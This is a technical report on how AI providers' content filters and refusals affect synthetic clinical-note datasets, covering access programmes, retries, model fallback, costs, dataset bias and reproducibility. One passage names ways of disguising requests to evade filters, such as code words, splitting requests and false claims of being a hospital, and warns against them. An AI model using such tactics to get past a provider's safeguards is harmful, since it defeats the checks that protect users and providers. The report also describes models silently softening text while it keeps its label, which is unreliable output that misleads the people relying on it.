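Only customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages, or those in an eligible programme, can apply to turn Azure's filters partly or fully off. In 2025, applicants for Microsoft's restricted services had to use an organisation's email address and select an intended use. Microsoft told them to expect a reply within five to ten business days, or sometimes longer.

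Microsoft can store prompts and answers for abuse monitoring and have people review them. Eligible customers that handle highly sensitive data can apply to change this through a separate form. A team that rewrites real notes might need this change as well as looser filters, but looser filters are probably enough for a team that works only with invented patients.

Bell's company applied for modified filters, and Microsoft rejected the application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged". Microsoft also told the company that it was not then accepting applications for managed status. Eligibility therefore depends partly on the customer's commercial relationship with Microsoft, so a large health service with an account manager could qualify even if a start-up sending the same prompts could not.

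Anthropic's equivalent is the new Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology-related work. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on access to Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can now apply for Mythos 5.2. As with version 5.1, switching from Fable to Mythos changes the safeguards but not the model.

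Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This should matter little for invented patients, but a hospital that sends real notes would have to check whether its data agreements allow this retention.

Verification relaxes the biology safeguards but doesn't remove them. It could plausibly help a team writing infection reports or poisoning notes, if Anthropic counts test data for clinical software as biomedical research. It would probably do little for a psychiatric team whose overdose notes trigger `general_harms`, because the programme's stated scope is biology.

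OpenAI offers its life science programme to select institutions that already have a service agreement, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each applicant's biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. Approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weaponisation or other acute risks and monitors for abuse. OpenAI does not mention self-harm in its published description of the programme.

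Google's cloud customers need approval less often, since they can turn off all but the fixed filters for prohibited content and sensitive personal information.

Approved access addresses the cause of refusals openly and keeps the sensitive facts in the notes. However, the application takes staff time and may be rejected, and approval usually covers only one provider. Applying makes most sense when refusals affect a whole category of patients, such as everyone with a serious infection.

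### Stating the purpose without disguising the content

Suppose a prompt reads, "Write a note about a man who took 30 paracetamol tablets." This leaves out who wants the note and why. A clearer version would add: "The patient is invented. Write the ward round note that a hospital doctor would record the next morning. We will use it to test software that drafts discharge summaries." If all of that is true, the team has clarified its request, and the filter can still check the drug and dose.

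This takes almost no effort, and it may help with model refusals in particular, since the models tested in IatroBench gave fuller health advice when a question was worded as if a doctor were asking it.

A stated purpose is weak evidence because the provider usually can't verify it and an attacker could copy it word for word. Providers therefore have a reason to train classifiers to give it little weight. Adding a purpose can also cause refusals. If a team adds "for a suicide-prevention dataset" to every prompt, even prompts about sprained ankles will contain the word "suicide". A pilot should compare the prompts with and without the addition.

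Disguising a request means changing it so that the filter misclassifies its content. Examples include replacing drug names with code words, splitting a blocked request into innocent-looking fragments, and falsely claiming to be a hospital. This can break the terms of use even if the resulting notes are harmless, because it evades the provider's safeguard. Microsoft warns that it may respond to recurring or severe abuse by suspending or ending a customer's access, which would stop the whole pipeline. The notes would probably also be worse, because if "sweets" replaces the drug name in an overdose case, the model has no cue to include blood tests or an antidote.

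A team can reword a prompt without disguising its request. Anthropic advises users of its apps that editing a previous message before retrying often helps. A practical test for disguise is whether someone at the provider who read the full prompt would be misled about what the team wanted.

Placeholders are harder to judge. A pipeline can ask for a letter with a blank for the NHS number and then insert an invented number with ordinary code. The model can write the letter without the number, and nothing in the request is misleading. Removing "30 paracetamol tablets" so that an overdose looks like a routine admission, and restoring it later, is much closer to disguise. It would also produce a poor note, since the treatment depends on the drug and the dose.

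### When a retry can help

A retry is worthwhile only if it has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Network faults often pass, and a model may word its second answer in a way that the output filter accepts. If a filter blocked the prompt, however, a retry sends it exactly the same text. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, that resubmitting a refused conversation to the same model triggers another refusal because the offending content is still in the history.

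Retries can help one pipeline much more than another with the same first-attempt refusal rate. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, the share of prompts still unfinished after three attempts is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

If 10% of prompts always fail and the other 90% fail one time in nine (11.1%), 20% of prompts again fail on the first attempt, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 = 0.20. But 10.1% are still unfinished after three attempts (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³). The table shows both cases for 1,000 prompts.

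| Attempts allowed | Unfinished, if every attempt has a 20% chance of failing | Unfinished, if 10% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 |

A pilot of about 120 calls can usually distinguish the two cases, which look the same in a log of first attempts. The team sends randomly chosen prompts, each about a different patient, until 20 have failed, which should take about 100 prompts. It then resends those 20 once, unchanged.

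If failures are independent, about 4 of the 20 prompts should fail again. If some prompts always fail, about 11 should, because the prompts that always fail make up half of the first failures and the other half still fail one time in nine. A team could treat 8 or more repeat failures as a sign of persistent refusals. If these were the only two possibilities, that rule would be wrong about 3% of the time when failures are independent and about 5% of the time when some prompts always fail. The real mix may lie in between. If the result is close to 8, the team can resend the prompts that failed twice.

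Many refusals probably do persist, as they did in DistressBench, where two retries would have recovered few of Fable 5's empty replies.

If the filter blocks two drafts of an overdose note and passes a third, the third may have passed because it was the mildest, so the team should check whether it has been softened. Repeated refusals can also count against the account, as they do when OpenAI enforces its biology rules. A sensible starting limit would be no retries for a blocked prompt and two for a blocked answer or a model refusal, which the team can adjust after the pilot. The limit should apply to each request, as Anthropic recommends, because several calls may fail within one larger task.

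### Switching models with Anthropic's fallback system

A second model will often accept what the first one refused, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with most of the health questions that triggered a fallback in the Fable 5 audit. But the second model may be weaker or write differently, and mixing models can change the data. Sending real records to a new provider may also require a separate data agreement, which a locally hosted open-weight model avoids.

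Anthropic has built switching into its API, in a feature still in beta. Its documentation covers Fable 5 and 5.1 and several Opus and Sonnet models, but does not yet list Fable 5.2. A developer adds a `fallbacks` setting to each request and chooses one of two modes:

- In automatic mode (`"default"`), Anthropic picks the second model according to the refusal category. For biology requests to Fable, this is currently Opus 5. If Anthropic recommends no model for the category, the refusal stands.
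- In named mode, the developer lists up to three models, and the API tries them in order. Anthropic restricts the choice. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* gives Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted models.

Automatic mode is easier to maintain, but Anthropic can change its recommendations halfway through a dataset. Named mode suits a notes pipeline better, because the team can test the second model beforehand and keep using it.

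Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch, not server errors or rate limits on the first model. If Fable replies in ordinary prose that it can't write about an overdose, or returns a softened note, the API treats the answer as a success, so the team's own code must detect such replies. The setting applies to one request at a time, so Bricken and colleagues advise checking every part of a program that builds its own requests, including the retry code.

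The API records each attempt in a field called `usage.iterations`. This matters because the name of the model that answered doesn't reveal whether the first model refused:

| What the response contains | What happened |
|---|---|
| A `message` entry for Fable and no fallback entry | Fable ran alone; the stop code shows whether it refused |
| A `message` entry for Fable, a `fallback_message` entry for Opus, and no final refusal | Fable refused and Opus answered |
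| Only a `fallback_message` entry for Opus | The API sent the request straight to Opus without trying Fable |
| Both entries, with `refusal` as the stop reason | Fable and Opus both refused |
| A refusal with a model named in `recommended_model` | The API could not run the fallback, for example because Opus was at its rate limit |

The API may skip Fable because of what Anthropic calls sticky routing. After a conversation switches models, the API sends later turns directly to the second model for about an hour, provided they also include the `fallbacks` setting. This avoids repeating a predictable refusal. But if a pipeline writes all of a patient's notes in one conversation, a refused admission note could mean that Opus writes the physiotherapist's note too, even though Fable might have accepted it. Fable could then write later notes in the same record, because the routing expires and Anthropic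 does not guarantee it. A team can measure Fable's own refusal rate by leaving the setting off.

If the program streams its answers and the classifier stops Fable mid-sentence, Opus continues from the partial text, so a single note can also come from two models. Without streaming, the API discards Fable's partial text and Opus writes the whole note, which is better for a dataset.

Rate limits can cause a run of refusals even when the fallback is working. A refused attempt counts against Fable's limit, and the second attempt counts against Opus's limit. If Opus is at its limit or overloaded, the API returns Fable's refusal. If a pipeline sends 1,000 requests a minute and Fable refuses 5%, Opus's limit must allow for an average of 50 requests a minute, but it could need to allow for several hundred if the program processes all the infection cases together. Shuffling the patients would spread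 out the demand. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for a gap between the two totals.

The built-in system returns an error if a batch request includes `fallbacks`, so the team has to collect the refused items and submit them to another model as a second job. On cloud services without the built-in system, Anthropic's SDK can switch models on the customer's side. It keeps follow-up requests on whichever model accepted the earlier one, so the program should create a separate record of that choice for each patient.

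### What refusals and fallback cost

If a classifier stops a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the prompt when the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`, but not when it is `general_harms` or `cyber`. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the text already produced, whatever the category. It charges separately for the fallback answer, at the second model's price.

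This policy is recent. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic did not charge for prompts blocked before any output. Anthropic now says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and does so only in categories where it measures few false positives. A team writing legitimate infection notes therefore pays when the classifier wrongly blocks its prompts, though usually not very much.

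Switching models can also raise costs. Prompt caching makes it much cheaper to resend text that a model has already processed, which suits pipelines that repeat a patient's history in every call, but a second model has to process that history from scratch. Anthropic refunds the difference through a fallback credit, which the built-in system applies automatically. A developer who writes the retry by hand must use the credit within five minutes and keep the prompt identical, so adding a sentence about the clinical setting forfeits it.

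A team that asks Fable 5.2 for 10,000 infection notes would pay $880 if each prompt has 6,000 tokens and each answer has 1,000, including any hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each note costs 4.8 cents for the prompt and 4 cents for the answer.

If the classifier refuses 500 requests (5%) under `bio` before Fable produces any text, the 9,500 successful notes cost $836 and the 500 refused prompts cost $24. According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so it can write the missing 500 notes for $27.50. The total is $887.50, only $7.50 more than if Fable had refused nothing.

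Staff time costs far more. The table assumes that a clinician costs $60 an hour and takes three minutes to review a note or 15 minutes to write one. It also assumes that Fable 5.1's billing rules apply to Fable 5.2, and it leaves out caching. The refusal rate and staff costs are illustrative.

| Response to the 500 refusals | Model charges | Staff cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record them as missing | $860.00 | $0 | $860.00 |
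| Retry twice on Fable 5.2, with every retry refused | $908.00 | $0 | $908.00 |
| Switch to Opus 5 without review | $887.50 | $0 | $887.50 |
| Switch to Opus 5 and review 100 notes | $887.50 | $300 | $1,187.50 |
| Switch to Opus 5 and review all 500 | $887.50 | $1,500 | $2,387.50 |
| Have a clinician write all 500 | $860.00 | $7,500 | $8,360.00 |

Two rounds of failed retries would cost $48, more than having Opus 5 write the notes. But the number of notes reviewed affects the total cost much more. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would probably reveal a common fault, such as missing antibiotic results, for a fifth of the cost of a full review. A safeguarding dataset might justify reviewing every note.

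The team could also use one cheaper model throughout, such as Opus 5.5. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for it, so 10,000 notes would cost $440 before any refusals. Opus 5.5 also has safety classifiers, so the team would need to run the same pilot on it.

### Recording an item as missing

If the second model also refuses, or the team doesn't want to mix models, the team should record the item as missing. This takes little effort and avoids passing off a softened note as a complete one. But the missing notes may all concern the same kind of patient, and leaving them out could then defeat the purpose of the dataset. For a few essential cases, such as a child who discloses abuse, paying a clinician for 15 minutes to write the note may be the best use of the budget.

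The entry for a missing note should give the intended diagnosis and the reason for stopping, such as "both models refused" or "fallback model at its rate limit", along with the usual log of each attempt. If a rate limit caused the failure, the team can safely resend the request the next day, but a note that both models refused will probably need a different prompt, approved access or a human author.

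## What refused requests do to the finished dataset

Refusals can greatly change what a dataset contains even when the overall refusal rate is low. Suppose a team requests 10,000 notes, of which 500 (5%) concern self-harm, and the service refuses 40% of those and 1% of the rest. The team loses 200 self-harm notes and 95 others, or 2.95% of the total. Only 300 of the 9,705 notes it receives concern self-harm, so their share falls from 5% to 3.1%.

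These rates are illustrative, because we found no study that reports refusals of synthetic notes by condition. Most of the measurements in this section come from real hospital notes, hate speech or paraphrased web text.

### How uneven loss works

Let s be the share of requested notes that concern a condition, r the refusal rate for those notes and q the refusal rate for all others. The overall loss is sr + (1 − s)q. The condition's share of the delivered notes is:

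s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − q)]

Refusals multiply the odds that a note concerns the condition by (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, in the example. If r and q are equal, the mix doesn't change, so a service that refused 40% of all requests would produce a smaller dataset with the right proportions.

Missing notes are especially hard to detect from the overall loss when a condition is rare. If only 50 of the 10,000 notes concerned self-harm, the same refusal rates would still remove 40% of those notes, but the total loss would be 1.2%, barely above the 1% for ordinary notes.

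Refusals can also be uneven within a condition. The 200 missing self-harm notes might break down like this:

| Severity | Requested | Refused | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of self-harm, no plan | 250 | 40 (16%) | 210 |
| A plan or a minor injury | 150 | 60 (40%) | 90 |
| An attempt that needed hospital treatment | 100 | 100 (100%) | 0 |

A count by condition would show 300 self-harm notes and give no sign that every serious attempt had gone.

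A filter can change the mix of ages and sexes in a dataset even if it doesn't respond to age or sex. In the June 2026 audit of Fable 5, health questions about reproduction and pregnancy triggered a fallback far more often than those about muscles and bones. If requests to write clinical notes followed a similar pattern, the missing notes would mostly be about women of childbearing age.

### Notes that keep the label but lose the content

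A pipeline usually takes each note's label from the specification used to request it. If the model describes an overdose as "admitted after taking medication", the note still carries the label "self-harm", and counting the delivered notes does not reveal the mismatch.

Suppose 60 of the 300 delivered self-harm notes are softened in this way. If the team tests a classifier on all 300, one that reads every note correctly will find 240 cases and appear to miss 20%. If the team trains a classifier on them, it may learn that any vague mention of medication indicates self-harm and then raise false alarms on real notes.

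A model that rarely refuses requests can still soften text often. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase sentences from the web, many of them offensive, without telling it to tone them down. It refused 232 of 70,041 requests (0.3%). But when language experts rated a sample, only 15.6% of the sentences they considered taboo were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% had become informal. The ratings measured offensiveness, so a paraphrase could drop a slur and keep every fact. Losing the slur would matter little in most ward round notes, but a safeguarding record may need to include the exact words a child reported hearing.

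In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 155,380 prompts to eight models to build training data for hate speech detectors. Half the prompts asked for favourable remarks about a group and half for unfavourable ones. A panel of automated judges rated about 4% of the commercial models' usable answers as hateful, compared with 15% to 19% for the open-weight models.

Uneven refusals could explain some of that gap, but not all of it. A model that declined only the unfavourable prompts would return mostly favourable remarks, but GPT-4o mini gave usable answers to 70.5% of the prompts, so at least 29% of its answers were to unfavourable ones. Even at that minimum, the judges rated at most about one in eight of its answers to unfavourable prompts as hateful. For Llama 3.1 8B, which answered nearly every prompt, the figure was more than one in three, if its hateful text came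 from the unfavourable prompts. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to have written milder text as well as refusing more often.

Language models do not always soften clinical text. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026), a language model rewrote psychiatrists' notes in everyday language. The researchers found distorted content and statements attributed to the wrong person, but no omissions. The notes already contained the sensitive facts, and rewriting such text may be easier than generating it from a specification.

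Mismatches between labels and text can make a detector trained on them much less accurate. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, used an open-weight model to write Spanish psychiatric sentences, each containing a chosen symptom. The sentences often mentioned other symptoms too, which were not labeled at first. A detector trained on this data had an average F1 score of 0.49 on real notes. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. After the team used an older pattern-matching program to label the extra symptoms, the score rose to 0.79. Softening causes the reverse mismatch, a label without its symptom, but the experiment did not measure the effect of that.

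### When the writer's style reveals the condition

Using a second model to write the refused notes fills the gaps, but a classifier can then learn to rely on that model's style instead of on symptoms. In the worked example, suppose that a second model writes all 295 refused notes. Of these, 200 (68%) concern self-harm, compared with 3.1% of the first model's notes. A program that flagged every note in the second model's style would find 40% of the self-harm notes, and about two-thirds of the notes it flagged would concern self-harm.

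The clue would still help the program on any test notes from the same pipeline, but not on real notes, which neither model wrote.

Researchers have studied the same problem in notes from different hospitals and call it confounding by provenance. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) describes models that learn to recognise where a note came from and use that to predict its label. For example, a model can treat an abbreviation common at one hospital as a sign of drug abuse if that hospital contributed most of the drug abuse cases.

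Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* by training classifiers on data in which the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversing the pattern for the test. The size of the problem depends heavily on the task. In predicting deaths from hospital notes, a standard classifier was right only 37% of the time in the group it handled worst. Discarding training notes until both sources had the same proportion of deaths raised this to 47%. On a drug abuse task, the same method raised accuracy in the worst group from 83% to 87%.

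These sources were mostly hospitals, but language models also have recognisable styles. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (2026) cites earlier work in which the style of model-written notes varied widely between models and prompts. If some models refuse to write text for a label more often than others, that label can become linked to the style of the models that comply. In the hate speech data from Zhang and colleagues, the three commercial models wrote 20% of the corpus, but would have written 37.5% if every model had answered equally often. They wrote only about 5% of the text that the judges rated as hateful.

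### Gaps in a patient's history

When notes form a series, losing a few can spoil many patients' records. For example, the 10,000 notes might describe 500 patients with 20 notes each, and 25 of those patients might account for all 500 self-harm notes.

If the service refuses each note independently at the rates above, about 388 of the other 475 patients will have complete histories. The 25 self-harm patients will almost certainly all have incomplete ones, because the chance that the service accepts all 20 of a patient's notes at 60% each is about 1 in 27,000. A team that keeps only complete histories would therefore lose 22% of its patients, including everyone who had harmed themselves. If the service instead refused every note for 40% of the self-harm patients and none for the other 60%, 15 of the 25 would have complete histories. Since refusals tend to cluster by patient, a real dataset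 would probably fall between these two cases.

Keeping incomplete patient histories causes a different problem, because the answer key may no longer match the notes. For example, a record might contain repeated paracetamol blood tests and a psychiatrist's visit, but no admission note describing the overdose that led to them. A program being tested on drafting discharge summaries cannot report an overdose that isn't in the record, but an answer key based on the original plan would count the omission as an error. The team therefore needs to rebuild the key from the notes that the program will see.

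The effect of a missing note on later notes depends on the pipeline. The NHS England prompts repeat earlier events, so a later note can still mention the overdose. If a pipeline passes forward only the earlier notes, the overdose would be missing from every later note too. Real records also have gaps, but a program trained on a dataset where the missing note is nearly always the overdose would learn a false pattern about hospital records.

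We found no study that measures the effect of missing notes in synthetic patient histories. The review by Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues groups methods for evaluating synthetic clinical text under similarity, privacy, structure and utility, and has no category for notes that are missing because the API refused the request.

### What experiments have measured

We also found no experiment that isolates the downstream harm caused by refusals. Such an experiment would require training the same classifier twice, once on a complete synthetic dataset and once on what remains after refusals, then testing both versions on real notes. Existing studies come close in different ways, but each also varies something besides the refusals.

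Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, removed training notes at random instead of by refusal. Their classifier identified real operation notes that described a cleft lip repair. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive note above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The AUC was 0.981 with all the training notes and 0.915 with only 5% of the positive notes, or about three or four. Adding notes written by GPT-4o raised it to 0.929, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

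A loss of 95% did surprisingly little harm in this case, perhaps because descriptions of the same operation tend to share distinctive terms, so a few examples may be enough. Accounts of self-harm vary much more, and a filter is likely to remove the most explicit ones rather than a random selection. The experiment therefore probably understates the damage that refusals could do to a psychiatric dataset.

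The *PersonaHate* study tested the effect of leaving whole groups out of training data. With 10,000 training examples from a single model, detectors trained on insults against 34 groups did better on outside tests than detectors trained on insults against only five. The paper reports a gain of 6.7 F1 points in its text but 2.3 in its table, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The clinical equivalent would be a dataset from which a filter had removed entire conditions.

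### Faults that filtering does not cause

Synthetic psychiatric text is often too explicit and too orderly, even when no requests are blocked. In *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write first-person accounts of depression, social anxiety and post-traumatic stress. A simple classifier then had an error rate of about 1% in identifying which depression accounts included suicidal thoughts.

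The classifier's task was unusually easy because it was given only synthetic accounts that named symptoms plainly and in a clear order. The researchers point out that real patients often deny suicidal thoughts or mention them indirectly, and that accounts of trauma can be fragmented. The *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* similarly warns that its own synthetic mental health notes lack some of the ambiguity and untidiness of real ones.

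This fault makes symptoms too obvious, while softening makes them too vague. Both can occur in one dataset, for example if every patient announces suicidal thoughts but none describes a method. Removing the filter would address only the missing methods.

In *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models*, GPT-4's sentences about Alzheimer's disease were much more uniform in length than those from real notes. Adding them to the training data raised a detector's precision on real notes from 0.73 to 0.88 but lowered its recall from 0.75 to 0.70, so it gave fewer false alarms but missed more real mentions. One would expect this result if the detector had learned mainly from clear examples. Filtering is an unlikely cause, since descriptions of memory loss seldom resemble forbidden content.

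Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) give better evidence that the two causes are separate in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. They generated toxic sentences with models whose refusals they had disabled, then used the sentences to train a program that rewrites abuse politely. Even without refusals, the models' writing was less varied than that of humans, who had used 390 different insults to the models' 293 to 386. Programs trained on the synthetic text did worse than those trained on human text in every comparison. The drop was 5% to 11% when the models based their toxic sentences on the neutral ones in the human-written dataset, and up to a third when they based them on film reviews.

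### What the remedies repair

A pipeline with a quota keeps sending requests until each condition has its planned number of notes. At a 40% refusal rate, 500 self-harm notes would take about 833 requests. Each request should preferably be for a new invented patient, since a refused prompt may never pass. But if the refusals follow the severity table above, the 500 notes would be about 350 mild cases, 150 moderate ones and no serious attempts.

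Setting a separate quota for each severity level shows where refusals have left too few notes, but it may not make up the shortfall. If the service accepted 5% of the most serious requests, 100 notes would take about 2,000 attempts. The accepted notes might also be the mildest cases at that level, and repeated high-risk requests can put the account at risk of suspension.

Weighting makes each delivered note count for more. A note's weight is the number requested in its category divided by the number delivered, so each self-harm note gets a weight of 500/300, or 1.67, and each other note gets 9,500/9,405, or 1.01. This restores self-harm to 5% of the weighted total. However, the 210 mild notes count as 350 and the 90 moderate notes as 150, while serious attempts are still missing.

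Weighting by severity does not help if no serious notes survive, because there is nothing to weight. If five of 100 survived, each would count 20 times, and so would any accidental detail in it, such as a patient who happened to be a student. Weighting is useful when the surviving notes resemble the missing ones, and it requires no new notes. A quota gives a similar mix with more variety because it adds new notes.

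Only new text can supply the missing cases. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a pipeline that built safety training data silently discarded 8,009 prompts, or 19.88% of the pool. A revised version completed the difficult items instead, reducing the failures to 79 (0.20%). These prompts were not clinical notes, but the result shows how much data a pipeline can lose because it was not designed to return to difficult items.

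Clinicians can write the notes that every model refuses. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 100 serious self-harm notes would take 25 hours and cost $1,500. But people write differently from models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared answers to general prompts and found that model-written answers were about three times as long as human ones and had a less varied vocabulary. If clinicians write only the serious self-harm notes, a short, irregular note becomes a sign of a suicide attempt in the dataset.

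Clinicians could also write ordinary notes, but it would take 1,900 of these to match the original dataset's 5% share of self-harm notes. A small team might do better to use the clinicians' self-harm notes for testing instead of training, along with some ordinary notes by the same clinicians.

Using one model for all notes on a condition can make the style problem worse. If the second model writes all 500 self-harm notes and the first model writes everything else, a classifier can identify the self-harm notes perfectly by style alone. To prevent this, the same model must also write the notes that the classifier will compare them with. If the second model accepts self-harm requests, the simplest solution is to have it write the whole dataset.

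Using a single model gives up some variety. In *PersonaHate*, using eight models instead of one raised detectors' F1 scores by 3.9 points with the same amount of training data. A team that wants several styles can use several models and give each the same share of every condition, including the ordinary ones.

Discarding notes after generation, the method that worked best for Tan and colleagues, can remove most of the dataset when one group is small. In the fallback example, the second model wrote 200 self-harm notes but only 95 others. To keep all 295 and match their proportions in the first model's notes, the team would have to cut the dataset from 10,000 notes to about 740. Planning the balance before generation wastes fewer notes.

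### Checking the finished dataset

The following checks compare what the team requested with what it received, then test whether the difference matters:

1. **Save the plan.** Before generation, list every requested note with its condition, severity, age group, sex and intended writing model. Without this list, nobody can calculate what is missing.
2. **Count what arrived.** For each category, record the notes requested, delivered and softened, and the model that wrote them. Count a softened note separately, even if its label is correct.
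3. **Compare delivery rates.** Check each characteristic on its own, then condition and severity together. Splitting by everything at once leaves too few notes to interpret: 20 conditions, three severities, five age groups, two sexes and two models make 1,200 categories, with about eight notes in each.
4. **Count complete histories.** Do this separately for patients with and without each sensitive condition.
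5. **Reverse the style clue.** Keep some of the first model's self-harm notes and the second model's ordinary notes out of the training data. If the classifier does much worse on these than on other unseen notes, it is probably relying on style.
6. **Test on real notes.** Report the results for each condition and, where possible, each severity.

A team may have chosen synthetic text because it could not get real notes, so testing on real notes is the easiest check to postpone. Moëll and Sand Aronsson did not test their classifiers on real text, and *Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation* (2026) left full validation on real clinical notes to future work. A hospital may be able to run the classifier on its own computers and share only the scores.

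Frydman-Gani and colleagues provide a good model for this test. They evaluated their detector on 358 real documents labelled by clinicians, and calculated a score for each of 109 psychiatric concepts. They chose the documents so that rare concepts would appear, but some concepts still had only a few examples, which is a problem for the severe cases that matter most here. If a classifier finds seven of ten real suicide attempts, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

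A classifier trained on synthetic text can score poorly on real notes for reasons other than refusals. The detector trained on synthetic text scored 0.79, against 0.86 when trained on real notes, although no commercial provider's filter had screened the text. If a classifier does somewhat worse on every condition, the general difference between synthetic and real writing is the more likely explanation. If it fails mainly on the categories with low delivery rates, the team can add clinician-written notes to some of them and retrain it. If only the categories with added notes improve, that is good evidence that the missing notes mattered.

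## Making a dataset reproducible when the filter can change

When a team calls a synthetic dataset reproducible, it could mean that others can reuse the released notes, rerun the pipeline to get similar notes, or regenerate exactly the same text. A change to a provider's filter mainly makes it harder to get similar notes from a rerun, because it cannot alter files people have already downloaded, and commercial services rarely guarantee identical text even when the filter stays the same.

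### Reuse, rerun and identical text

Anyone who downloads the NHS England dataset gets the same notes on the same 70 patients, whatever later happens to GPT-4o or its filters. The main precaution is to name the exact release, because Poulett and colleagues plan three levels. Silver, the only one released so far, had no clinician review. Gold will have it, and Bronze may come from newer models without extra validation. A filter can still refuse the downloaded notes if someone sends them to a commercial model, for example to test a summarising tool, but this affects the test and leaves the dataset unchanged.

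A rerun should produce the same mix of patients at the same quality, even if the wording differs. NHS England designed its pipeline to work with any platform or model, but has tested it with GPT-4o on Palantir Foundry. If the filter blocked 2% of overdose notes in the original run and 40% in a rerun, the new dataset would have too few overdose notes, even with the same code and prompts.

Identical text is harder to get because a model chooses its words partly at random. Some providers accept a seed, a number that makes those choices more repeatable. OpenAI describes the result as "mostly deterministic". Microsoft warns that answers can differ even when the seed and the system fingerprint (a code identifying the provider's current configuration) both match. It also warns that requests allowing longer answers tend to vary more, which is a problem for anyone generating full clinical notes. Cohere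 warns that model updates may invalidate a seed. Anthropic has removed temperature, the usual control on randomness, from the October 2026 version of its API, according to its *Model deprecations*. If the exact wording matters, the team should save the text.

### What the providers promise about their filters

A dated model name such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` identifies a model but not its content filter. The provider can retrain the filter, replace it, or change its default thresholds without renaming the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

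Google makes the clearest promise. It says that the adjustable filters on its cloud platform have no versions of their own and that it does not update them for a model version it has already released. Staying on one model version should therefore keep those filters unchanged. The promise does not cover the filters that users cannot adjust. For many pipelines, those are the only Google filters that apply, because the adjustable ones are off by default on recent models.

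Microsoft's customers have no such assurance. *Updates to content filtering?* (Donoher, 2025), a post on Microsoft's forum, describes a program that used GPT-4 on Azure to convert incident reports into structured data, rather than to write notes. In July 2025, Azure's self-harm filter blocked one prompt about 60% of the time. Some weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and filter settings. Donoher does not give the number of calls, but if the block rate were still 60%, five passes in a row would have about a 1% chance.

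A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft has no public log of filter changes and can adjust its classifiers without changing the API version. Microsoft's release notes are consistent with this. They list new filter features, including a way to choose a filter configuration for each request (March 2025) and a filter for personal information (October 2025), but no classifier update in July or August 2025. Microsoft does announce some policy changes, such as a new default policy, DefaultV2, which appeared in *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* in July 2024. A team can therefore learn about a new default policy from the release notes but might never learn that a classifier was retrained.

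None of this proves that the filter changed in Donoher's case, and a suspected change can turn out to be a mistake in the settings. Lee, a developer at LG Electronics, asked Microsoft in early 2026 why Azure was letting sensitive prompts through. Microsoft's staff supplied filter settings that blocked the prompts, and Lee confirmed the fix worked.

Azure makes the filter settings easy to record. Microsoft stores each custom configuration as a policy object, which a team can publish with its dataset, and the current default is named `Microsoft.DefaultV2`. However, a saved policy records the thresholds but not the version of the classifier that produced the scores, so two runs with the same policy could still block different notes.

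Automatic fallback on Anthropic's API can also change, because Anthropic sets the routing on its own servers and does not publish it for each model. Even if a team names its own fallback models, the classifier that triggers the switch can change. OpenAI's system fingerprint covers the model weights, infrastructure and other configuration that generate an answer. That definition does not clearly include a separate safety check, so a matching fingerprint is weak evidence that the filter is the same.

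A permanently fixed filter would also have drawbacks. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* says the company will keep improving the technology, and the change Donoher noticed made the service more useful. Providers could keep updating their classifiers and still help reproducibility by publishing a version number and date for each one.

### When the provider retires the model

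A rerun also fails if the model has been retired, but this is usually much easier to notice than a filter change. Anthropic's API returns a 404 "not found" error for every request to a retired model, whereas a filter change might remove only a few notes.

The NHS England pipeline already has this problem. OpenAI will shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o in its API on 14 January 2027, less than seven months after Poulett and colleagues published their paper on 29 June 2026. In June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire every GPT-4o version on Azure even earlier, on 1 October. These dates can change. *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* (Mamidgi, 2026) quotes an earlier notice that set 31 March as the retirement date for two of those versions.

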